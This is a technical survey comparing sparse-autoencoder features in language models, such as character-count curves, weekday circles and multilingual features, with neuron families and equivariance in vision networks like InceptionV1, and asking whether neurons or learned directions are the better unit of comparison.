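Lists of neurons leave out features that the network spreads over many neurons. The sparse autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer transformer recovered some of them. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. Only one of the model's 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model uses it.

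The Arabic feature is a context feature, which responds to a kind of text rather than a particular word. Other context features respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues chose these examples because scripts and codes are easy to check automatically, so these features are probably cleaner than a typical one.

Token-in-context features respond to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. One dictionary had more than a hundred features for "the" in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes several features that fire only on apostrophes, including one for "I'll" and "they'll" and similar phrases, and another for words like "don't" and "won't". Such features can be arranged in a grid, with tokens along one side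 and contexts along the other. Each row or column is a family in the strict sense, meaning a group of close variants. The number of cells isn't fixed, because larger dictionaries divide features more finely, which researchers call feature splitting.

Every feature in the one-layer model can be described both by what activates it and by how it affects the output. Only the unembedding follows the MLP layer, so each feature raises and lowers the logits of particular tokens almost directly. The feature for "the" in mathematics raises the logits of words such as "denominator". It also fires on "special" and "this", which fits a feature that predicts a mathematical noun phrase better than one that detects "the". The two descriptions are harder to combine in a deep model, where a feature in an early layer acts mostly on later features.

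### From tokens to context to output

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) analysed 3.5 million sparse-autoencoder features in five models and found that single-token features are concentrated in the first layer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 3.9 million features and six models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of single-token features are in layer 0, but in Gemma models they are spread over layers 0 to 4. Features in general also change abruptly after the first layer. In GPT-2 Small, 87% of all layer 0 features have no close match in layer 1, while only 16% of layer 1 features have no close match in layer 2. Single-token features persist across layers more than polysemantic ones do. These results fit the idea that the first layer mainly records which token is present, before attention has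 brought in much context.

The 91% refers to only 364 features, because the criteria were strict. A feature's strongest activation had to exceed the next by a wide margin, at least 60% of its top 20 tokens had to be the same word, and that word had to be complete. Without the requirement for a complete word, the count rises to 4,227. The count also depends heavily on the autoencoder. One kind, trained on Gemma, yielded about 46 times the share of single-token features that another kind yielded on Llama. But Cho and colleagues found 2,872 in Llama as well when they searched by each feature's direction instead of its activations.

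Some single-token features reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned, since Bricken and colleagues still obtained many of them after shuffling their transformer's weights. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) treats features that respond to very few tokens as probable by-products of having to reconstruct the current token. In its modified autoencoders, fewer than 5% of the features responded strongly to any single token. It is also unclear whether such features become more or less common as models grow. Whole-word features are rarer in the larger Gemma models than in GPT-2 Small, but Voita and colleagues found more token-detecting neurons in larger OPT models. These findings may both be right, because the first comparison counts learned directions and the second counts neurons.

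The effect of a single-token feature depends on its depth in the model. Cho and colleagues deleted these features one at a time in Gemma-2-2B. Deleting one in a late layer lowered the token's own logit 13 to 30 times as much as deleting one in an early layer, but early deletions disrupted the layers that followed roughly 7 to 16 times as much as late ones did.

A similar progression appears in frequently active features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some features in early layers track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the". The last layer contains alphabet features, which relate to the first letter of the next token, whereas the alphabet neurons in GPT-2 respond to the current token.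 One of these features promotes many tokens beginning with R. The researchers also found a pair of features that affects entropy through the final normalization, much as entropy neurons do. They explained fewer than half of the frequently active features, so the progression may be less orderly than these examples suggest.

Some frequently active features in the middle layers seem to have no fixed meaning. They follow the current topic within a text, but the topics differ from text to text. One pair of these features followed facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic it had followed in that text. For the pairs with the clearest effects, a language model judge could almost always relate the result to examples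 from the same text, but it answered "unclear" in 53% to 80% of cases when given examples from other texts. The features may be placeholders for whatever the text is about, although they might instead represent something general that nobody has managed to describe.

### Abstract and multilingual features

Larger models have features for much more abstract things than scripts and apostrophes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Bricken and colleagues had looked for emotion features in their one-layer model and found no clear example.

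*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows in which layers abstract concepts appear. The researchers built a tool that estimates which words any activation vector would generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While the model counted, the tool found words in the middle layers that the model never wrote, such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway". In the last few layers, it found the next token instead. It found mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, but they may still contain information, since the tool finds only what the model could readily put into words, and in its basic form only single tokens.

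Multilingual features respond to the same concept in different languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B often represent grammatical number, gender and tense with directions that many languages share. Removing only these shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical concepts nearly to chance across languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). They also found highly similar features across languages, and separate mechanisms for producing each language.

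In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features shared across the three languages represent "small" and the idea of an opposite, while other features represent the language. The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the synonym features had to be about six times as strong as normal. On longer translated passages, features in the middle layers overlapped most across languages, while those near the start and end of the model were largely specific to one language. However, the shared features act more directly on English words than on their equivalents in other languages.

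### Comparison with the vision families

Here, a parallel between vision and language models is "measured" if researchers have applied the same test to both. None of the parallels in the following table meets that standard, so all of them are analogies, even where the findings for each kind of model are solid.

| Family in language models | Closest family in vision models | Status of the parallel |
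|---|---|---|
| Single-token and alphabet features in early layers | Edge and colour detectors in early layers | Analogy: both stay close to the raw input |
| Topics, emotions and other abstract concepts | Object parts and objects in later layers | Analogy: researchers measured the change with depth in both, but by different methods |
| Multilingual features | Neurons for a dog's head facing either way | Analogy: both respond to one thing in several forms |
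| Position features | Features for a location in the picture, in vision transformers | Analogy |
| Pairs of features with opposite directions | Gabor filters and their negatives | Analogy, with a likely common cause |
| Previous-token and token-in-context features | None known | – |
| Entropy neurons and neurons that switch off attention heads | None known | – |

Language models go from features for one language to multilingual features, much as InceptionV1 "unions over" left-facing and right-facing dog heads, but nobody has shown from the weights that the pathways join in the same way. Language models also have to return to a specific language to produce their answer, whereas an image classifier can label a dog without recovering which way it was facing.

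The pairs of opposites probably arise because a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative value, so a network needs two neurons to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The frequently active features that Sun and colleagues studied also tend to come in opposite pairs. However, sparse autoencoders cannot output negative feature values either, so the pairing may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

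Some language model families are missing from vision models because the architectures differ. A convolutional network has no attention heads, so it can't have neurons that switch them off, and InceptionV1 lacks the final LayerNorm that entropy neurons act through. Prediction and suppression neurons may well have counterparts, since the last layers of a classifier must also raise and lower the scores of its classes, but the vision catalogues mostly describe neurons by what activates them rather than by how they affect the output. The clearest vision families with no known counterpart in language models are the curve and high-low frequency detectors, which repeat one pattern at a series of angles. The nearest candidates in language models are features that track how many characters a line of text contains.

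## Do language models have anything like rotated copies of a feature?

Language models have families of features that divide up a continuous quantity much as curve detectors divide up angles. The best-studied family tracks how many characters a line of text contains. But the rotated copies in vision models correspond to rotation, which can be applied to any image, and few operations on text are that general.

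### Equivariance in vision networks

A function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a matching way. In symbols,

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

for every input *x* and every transformation *g* in some set, such as the rotations. On the left, *g* acts on the input. On the right, it acts on the activations, where it may be a quite different operation. Convolutional networks are equivariant to shifts by design, apart from complications at the borders and in layers that shrink the map of activations. As *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* explains, they are not in general equivariant to reflection or rotation, although training can make them approximately so.

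*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied the definition to InceptionV1's ten curve detectors. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of their activations at one position in an image, and let *g* turn the image about that position by 36°, a tenth of a full circle. Then *g* acts on the list by moving each activation to the next place. If a curve produces (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the turned curve should produce (0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Ten turns return both the image and the list to their original state.

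The real family satisfies this only approximately, because it has gaps in the angles it covers. A turn of 18° causes a different problem, because it puts the curve midway between two detectors and no reordering of the list gives the right activations. The feature manifold that Fel and colleagues found handles this case better, since a point can move around a loop by any amount.

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which *g* leaves the activations unchanged. A pair of detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads is equivariant to mirror reflection, because flipping the photograph swaps their activations. The later neuron that responds to a head facing either way is invariant.

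Rotation is the most common transformation in InceptionV1's early layers. Curve and high-low frequency detectors repeat only after a full turn, line detectors after 180°, and some detectors for hatched textures after 90°. Gorton confirmed the difference between curves and lines automatically, using records of how learned features change as the image turns. Features also have copies at different scales, usually in different layers, with detectors for small circles in earlier layers and for large ones in later layers. Copies in different hues occur up to the seventh or eighth layer, such as neurons that detect one colour surrounded by its opposite. For colour-contrast detectors, moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as turning the detector by 180°, because both swap the two sides.

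In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirror-image pairs become more common, including pairs of detectors for dog snouts and for a person beside an animal. Olah and colleagues also counted looser cases that don't correspond to any simple operation on an image, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of one dog-head detector. They reported at least some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

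### Equivariant circuits

In an equivariant family, the weights are transformed copies of one another, just as the features are. High-low frequency detectors are the simplest example, because their inputs are mostly insensitive to orientation. A detector for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right has its positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left. Rotating the weights 90° clockwise moves those positive weights to the top, which gives the detector for fine texture above coarse. If the image rotates with the weights, every product of a weight and an activation stays the same, so the rotated detector responds to the rotated image exactly as the original detector did to the original image.

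The same arrangement can run in reverse. Neurons for a green area surrounded by purple read from green-purple contrast detectors at many angles, and their weights follow the high-low pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. When both layers contain rotated copies, as with small and large curve detectors, only the relative angle matters. If *T* is a rotation and *W* the weight from neuron *a* to neuron *b*, then approximately

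$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

Some architectures impose this equation. Olah and colleagues trained a rough relative of InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but its fifth layer contained counterparts of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented-fur detectors. This suggests that the human grouping had picked out the right shapes, since the network learned many of the same ones when it had to rotate whatever it learned. It can't show that copies form naturally, because the design guaranteed that they would exist.

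### How equivariant are whole networks?

Hand-picked families may make the evidence for rotated copies look stronger than it is. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, searched for copies automatically. For each neuron, they recorded the activation map for a rotated image, then found the neuron in the same layer whose map for the original image, rotated by the same angle, correlated best with it. In a small network they trained on handwritten digits, this correlation was much higher in the early and middle layers than the invariance score, which compares a neuron only with itself. The network had therefore learned copies rather than symmetrical features. Some of the difference comes from the measure, since the best match among many neurons can never be worse than the match with one of them. Rotating the training digits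 made no visible difference until late in the network.

Bruintjes and colleagues also measured six large image classifiers. Rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers had little relation to accuracy, so it is unclear how much the rotated copies help. They found more equivariance inside convolutional networks than inside vision transformers. This seems to conflict with Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, who examined hundreds of models and found that transformers are often the more equivariant of the two. But Gruver and colleagues compared the models on shifts of the image, and mostly asked how the final output changed. Their measure applies a tiny transformation $g_t$, undoes it at the output and takes the rate of change:

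$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\lim_{t\to 0}\frac{g_t^{-1}\cdot f(g_t\cdot x)-f(x)}{t}$$

The measure is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. Much of the error came from aliasing, in which detail too fine for a layer's grid turns into false coarse patterns that move by the wrong amount. The measure doesn't test for neurons that swap places, so it provides little evidence about feature families.

*Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations* presents a more direct challenge. It reports that neurons in four visual areas of the mouse cortex respond to rotated images in a way that fits equivariance, and that responses are more invariant in higher areas. Common convolutional networks also become more invariant with depth, but they are not rotation-equivariant. The recordings, which Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) released as *Calcium imaging data for "Equivariant neuronal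 populations enable simultaneous tuning and invariance"*, come from three mice that saw 92 objects at 15 orientations.

The finding is compatible with the curve detectors. A whole layer is equivariant only if every feature has its full set of copies, and in InceptionV1 only some families come close. A convolutional network can therefore have equivariant families without being equivariant as a whole. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) used objects seen from many viewpoints and found that equivariance was also weak in a high-level visual area of primates, no stronger than in a deep network or in the raw pixels.

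A theorem gives one reason why such families might form. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that if a network's overall function is equivariant, its active neurons must be equivariant layer by layer, often by swapping places. This holds if the function determines the weights up to harmless changes such as reordering neurons. Whether ReLU networks meet this condition is an open problem. The theorem fits mirror images better than rotations, because a flipped photograph of a dog looks ordinary, while an upside-down one is rare. It also requires a transformation that acts on the inputs, and such transformations are scarce in language.

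### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The closest known parallel in a language model is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens with no information about their length on the page. To break a line in the right place, it has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

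Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found ten features whose average activation depended smoothly on the number of characters so far in the line. In one example, two of them fired at roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. As the count grows, each feature fades while the next becomes active, and usually two are active at once. The researchers compared these features to curve detectors and to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. One difference is that the later features cover wider ranges, as though the model counted less precisely further along the line.

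The ten features can also be described as a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150, and looked for the directions in which these 150 averages varied most. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance, and in them the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Adding up only the ten features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. A linear formula predicts the count from the residual stream almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along one straight direction.

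Two experiments tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional space. In the first, the researchers deleted the directions in which the averages varied most and compared the effect with deleting random directions. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. That shows that line breaking depends on something in this space, though not necessarily the count. In the second, they took a line that had reached 42 characters, where the next word was "aluminum", and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for some other count *c*:

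$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}}=\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{42}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. This experiment doesn't rely on the ten features, which could have been a by-product of the method for finding them.

The model then compares the count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at line-break tokens along a second curve. An attention head computes inner products between vectors from different tokens, and these determine where it attends. In certain heads, the weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. With an offset of five, for instance, a count of 45 would line up with a width of 50, and a count of 70 with a width of 75. The head therefore attends strongly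 to the earlier line break only when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

This is the closest thing to an equivariant circuit in the line-breaking study. How well a count matches a width depends on the difference between them, just as the weight between two curve detectors depends on their relative angle. The definition of equivariance also roughly applies. If *g* adds a character to the line, the count moves a little way along its curve in the activations, and the heads' weights show that a linear map can produce this movement.

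But the correspondence is loose. The curve has two ends, unlike a circle, and because their ranges widen, the features don't simply swap activations. Adding characters to a text also changes much more than its length. The count is easy to disrupt, too. When the researchers inserted "@@" into a prompt without lengthening the line, the model got worse at predicting the line break. In records of code changes, this string marks a place where counting may need to restart, and heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@".

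### Why the curve ripples

The count curve bends more than it has to to get from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise between precision and the number of dimensions used. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish neighbours, some of their vectors would have to be very long, and the model's normalization steps would shrink them. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinct and all the vectors about the same length.

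The winding has a side effect called ringing. Suppose there are twelve points on a circle, and each should be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. With only five dimensions, a good approximation is to keep a constant and the waves that complete one and two cycles. If all five get equal weight, two points separated by the angle Δ have the similarity

$$s(\Delta)=\frac{1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos 2\Delta}{5}$$

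For gaps of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 180°, this gives 1, 0.75, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.05 and 0.2. The similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again, although distant points were meant to be unrelated. The vectors for Haiku's character counts show the same pattern. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in the count curve than the best possible set of directions, even though the waves don't account for the widening ranges.

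Curves in images produce the same geometry. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Olah predicted similar ripples in InceptionV1's curve detectors, and Gorton then observed them. Fel and colleagues measured the same kind of waves in the curve manifold, and the waves that complete two and three cycles per turn make the loop ripple. Moving along such a curve is a linear operation because each wave rotates within its own plane. A rotation by 18° is therefore no harder to represent than one by 36°, even though no reshuffling of ten neurons could represent the 18° rotation.

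The discrete features are less certain than the curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders also cover a manifold in Llama 3.1 8B with features that each respond to one stretch of it. But the autoencoders may create these divisions themselves. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a plain circle, which has no natural divisions. The autoencoders kept lowering their loss by dividing the circle into more and smaller pieces, up to dozens. A row of overlapping features in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model itself divides up the quantity.

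Dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's character count into very similar ranges, so this result is less of a problem for Haiku's features than it might seem. Some splitting did occur, as three features covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but responded most strongly at different line widths. The evidence from InceptionV1 is still stronger on this point because its ten curve detectors are neurons and could be found without an autoencoder, although Gorton needed one to fill the gaps between them.

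### Weekdays and months

Weekdays and months come closer to rotation, because they form cycles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to calculate, for example, which day comes four days after Friday. If Monday is 0, Friday is 4, and adding 4 gives 8. Subtracting a full week leaves 1, which is Tuesday. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, adding four days is the same as rotating by four sevenths of a full circle, or about 206°.

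Curves in photographs occur at every angle, but there are only seven weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles respect a continuous notion of time, which suggests that the points between days have meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked for such points in ordinary web text. Its researchers took short excerpts ending in a weekday and made versions of each with the other six days. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points by the same amount in the same direction, and did not rotate them around the ring. A well-chosen prompt might still put a point between two days, but everyday text seems to use seven separate positions. If so, weekday features resemble a family of curve detectors less than character-count features do.

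### Symmetry in language statistics

Turning a picture explains why a vision network might need curves at many angles. Nobody rotates text, so the circles in language models need some other explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur together. For words *i* and *j*, let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their frequencies and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which they appear near each other. The theory starts from the table

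$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry in the co-occurrence table is positive if two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Simple models that represent each word by one vector learn vectors whose inner products approximate this table. Karkada and colleagues observed that the entries for pairs of months depend mainly on how far apart the months are, so the entry for January and February is about the same as the entry for November and December. They proved that the month vectors must then consist of waves.

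For example, in a made-up table for the four seasons, each season has the value 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite. After subtracting the average, 0.45, these become 0.55, −0.05 and −0.45. Vectors with these inner products lie at the corners of a square, on a circle of radius 0.71, except that spring and autumn are raised by 0.22 and summer and winter are lowered by the same amount. The circle comes from the wave that completes one cycle a year, and the smaller up-and-down movement comes from the wave that completes two. The same mathematics gives an open, rippled curve for historical years, which do not repeat. These shapes also match the internal representations of large language models.

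Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and 1,000-dimensional word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. A handful of other strongly seasonal words, like "ski" and "beach", were enough to recover the order. The proofs cover only models with one fixed vector per word, but large models adjust a word's representation to its context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

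This theory does not directly explain the character counts, because no word means "42 characters into the line" and so there are no co-occurrences to count. The mathematics is still nearly identical, since both accounts start from similarities that depend only on distance and keep the largest waves. The similarities come from the text in this theory, whereas for character counts they come from the need to tell nearby counts apart.

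*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory from cycles to other kinds of symmetry. The predicted and actual vectors for the months of the year had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. In the activations of five of seven language models, the representations of stars and other celestial objects follow waves on a sphere, as the theory predicts if co-occurrence depends on distance in the sky.

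Their other example, the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, is closer to image rotation. Moving a chord up or down, or swapping major for minor by inversion, leaves the statistics of which chords occur together roughly unchanged, and this symmetry accounts for 82% of their structure. The theory matched vectors computed from these statistics almost perfectly, and it also matched the activations of ChordBERT, a model trained on chord sequences. A whole chorale can be transposed and remain a chorale, just as a whole photograph can be rotated, but this example comes from music rather than prose.

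### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Curve detectors in vision models and character-count features in language models are two families that share no features but represent a quantity in a similar way. In each family, overlapping features trace a rippled curve, and a linear map can move a point along it.

The parallel with vision fails because text has no comparable transformation. Rotating a photograph rotates its edges, curves and fur together, so one operation links many families of features and the weights between them. Adding characters to a line changes the features for the character count and the space remaining, but it has no orderly effect on features for topics or grammar. Moving every month in a text forward by one does even less, and usually makes the text false or odd, for example by putting Christmas in January. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues describe is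 in the average statistics of words, and need not hold for any particular sentence.

Some changes to text resemble reflection. Switching the case of a word's first letter, or adding or removing the space before it, can apply to almost any word, and doing it twice restores the original. GPT-2's near-duplicate neurons for the four versions of "on" might therefore be the counterpart of left-facing and right-facing dog heads. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the same change relates the neurons for many different words, and that the neurons' weights change correspondingly. Translation into another language also applies widely, but it has no exact inverse, and the known multilingual features mostly ignore the language, so they are closer to invariant features than to copies.

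### Copies of a word in different roles

Another candidate is a set of features for the same token in different roles. A comma, for example, can be the current token, the previous token or the token that the model is about to write. GPT-2 has neurons for the first two roles. In the line-breaking study, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an output feature for the third role, though for a different word, which Gurnee and colleagues labelled "say aluminum". This feature and one for the approaching end of the line together activated a feature that predicts a line break when the next word is too long.

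In a language model, the transformation is a shift in token position instead of a rotation. If "the current token is a comma" is true at one position, "the previous token is a comma" is true at the next. An attention head that looks one token back could produce the second feature from the first. Such a head applies the same matrix to everything it copies, so it would convert "current" into "previous" in the same way for every token. The weights would then repeat from token to token, as the weights of high-low frequency detectors repeat from angle to angle.

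Even if language models do work this way, the resemblance to rotated copies is limited. Moving one step along the text changes a token's role but doesn't turn it into a different token, such as a comma into a semicolon. Each token therefore has its own short series of copies, which doesn't return to its starting point as a full rotation does. A "say X" feature fits this series only in part. It belongs one step before X, where the model doesn't yet have the next token as input, so the feature reflects a prediction that may be wrong.

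So far this is mainly an argument from the architecture. To test it, one could collect the features for several hundred words in two roles, use half of the words to fit a single linear map from the features in one role to those in the other, and check whether the map predicts the features for the remaining words.

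## Should neurons or learned directions be compared?

Comparisons between vision and language models should use the same unit. The early work on InceptionV1 described single neurons, whereas most recent work on language models describes the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. Differences between their findings may therefore reflect the choice of unit rather than the models. Learned directions are usually easier to interpret than neurons in both kinds of model, but they also depend on the SAE's dictionary size and random seed.

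Comparing neurons can miss features that two models share. Suppose both models represent the same eight independent features, all with the same variance. In one model, each feature has its own neuron. The other has the same activations, but rotated so that every neuron mixes all eight features in equal amounts. A neuron that mixes *k* such features has a correlation of 1/√*k* with each of them (ignoring the sign), which is 0.35 here. At the threshold of 0.5 that some studies use, no neurons would match, although the two models hold the same information along different axes.

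Learned directions can instead hide a difference between models. An SAE is trained to approximate any activations as a sum of a few directions, whether or not the model stored information that way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that automatically generated explanations of the resulting features could still score well. Finding readable features in two models is therefore weak evidence that the models are alike.

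### Superposition in InceptionV1

A neuron in the tenth layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argued that it does not detect some subtle property common to all three, because its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Neurons like this one make the weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

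The clean car detector is in the eighth layer, and the ninth layer spreads the car feature over its dog neurons. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty telling them apart. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. A catalogue of neurons would list a car detector in the eighth layer and none in the ninth, even though the ninth layer still carries the information about cars. Comparing neurons instead of directions can thus create a difference between two layers of the same network.

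### Are vision neurons cleaner?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) that polysemantic neurons seem to be an especially severe problem in ordinary transformer language models. This was an impression from their own work, and they measured only language models. Evaluators looked at about 20 text excerpts on which a neuron fired strongly and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They succeeded for about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models.

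The purpose of the experiment was to test an activation function that might produce cleaner neurons, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}\odot\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so large activations suppress small ones. It turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which weakens any feature spread evenly over many neurons. The share of readable neurons rose to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

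Some of this gain may be illusory. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after it, which restored performance. The LayerNorm scales small activations back up, so features spread over many neurons can still pass through the layer while being harder to detect. Still, the experiment shows that architecture affects how readable neurons look even when the training data and task stay the same. Cleaner neurons in a vision model could therefore result from its architecture rather than from processing images.

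The 35% figure also depends on who judges and which activations they see. One of the three evaluators accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly may respond to many things when it fires weakly.

Bricken and colleagues addressed this problem by drawing examples from the whole range of activations. One of the researchers scored 162 neurons and SAE features from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant, very roughly, that the unit was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In a separate automated test, a language model used descriptions of the units to predict which tokens they would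 promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A one-layer model with 512 neurons may have to share its neurons among features more than a large model does, so the median of 0 might not hold for other models.

These results show that many neurons in language models are hard to interpret, but they don't show that vision neurons are easier. The InceptionV1 taxonomy is not a comparable measurement, because its compilers sorted neurons into families and did not score them blind. The curve detectors are easy to interpret, but they are not a random sample. InceptionV1's neurons may be easier to interpret than those in language models, especially in its early layers, but showing this would require the same blind test on both kinds of model.

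It is even less certain for vision models in general. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They asked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a unit form a natural group, such as whales. For each unit, they found the smallest category containing all of these classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They then calculated the share of that category's classes that activated the unit. For example, a unit that fires for four of a category's five classes scores 0.8.

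| Units in DINOv2 | Number tested | Score above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 |

If the original coordinates had scored above 0.99 as often as the SAE features did, about 60 of them would have passed that mark. But these coordinates belong to the vector that summarizes the whole image, which is part of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them to be meaningful. The result is a reason not to interpret a vision transformer coordinate by coordinate, but it is little evidence about the neurons of a convolutional network. The measure also automatically gives a score of 1 to units that respond to a single class. Stronger evidence comes from 90 features in one late layer that respond to several classes and cover their category completely, including features for whales, woodwind instruments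 and warships.

### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

Researchers using SAEs on InceptionV1 have found features missing from the catalogue of neurons. The best-known are the additional curve detectors that Gorton found, but the same five layers contain others. A neuron in the second layer that did not fit the taxonomy contributes to separate features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. In the fifth layer, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side separates into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both at the same angle.

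Features can also extend across the parallel branches of a layer. From the fourth layer on, InceptionV1 has branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained SAEs on a single branch in each of the fourth and fifth layers, expecting each feature to stay on the branch with the most suitable filter size. In a later SAE for the entire fifth layer, no feature lies wholly on the branch with 5 × 5 filters, and the most concentrated one has only about 80% of its positive weight there. The features most concentrated on that branch tend to be curve detectors, the best-studied family, so other features in the layer may be less neatly divided among branches than curve detectors are.

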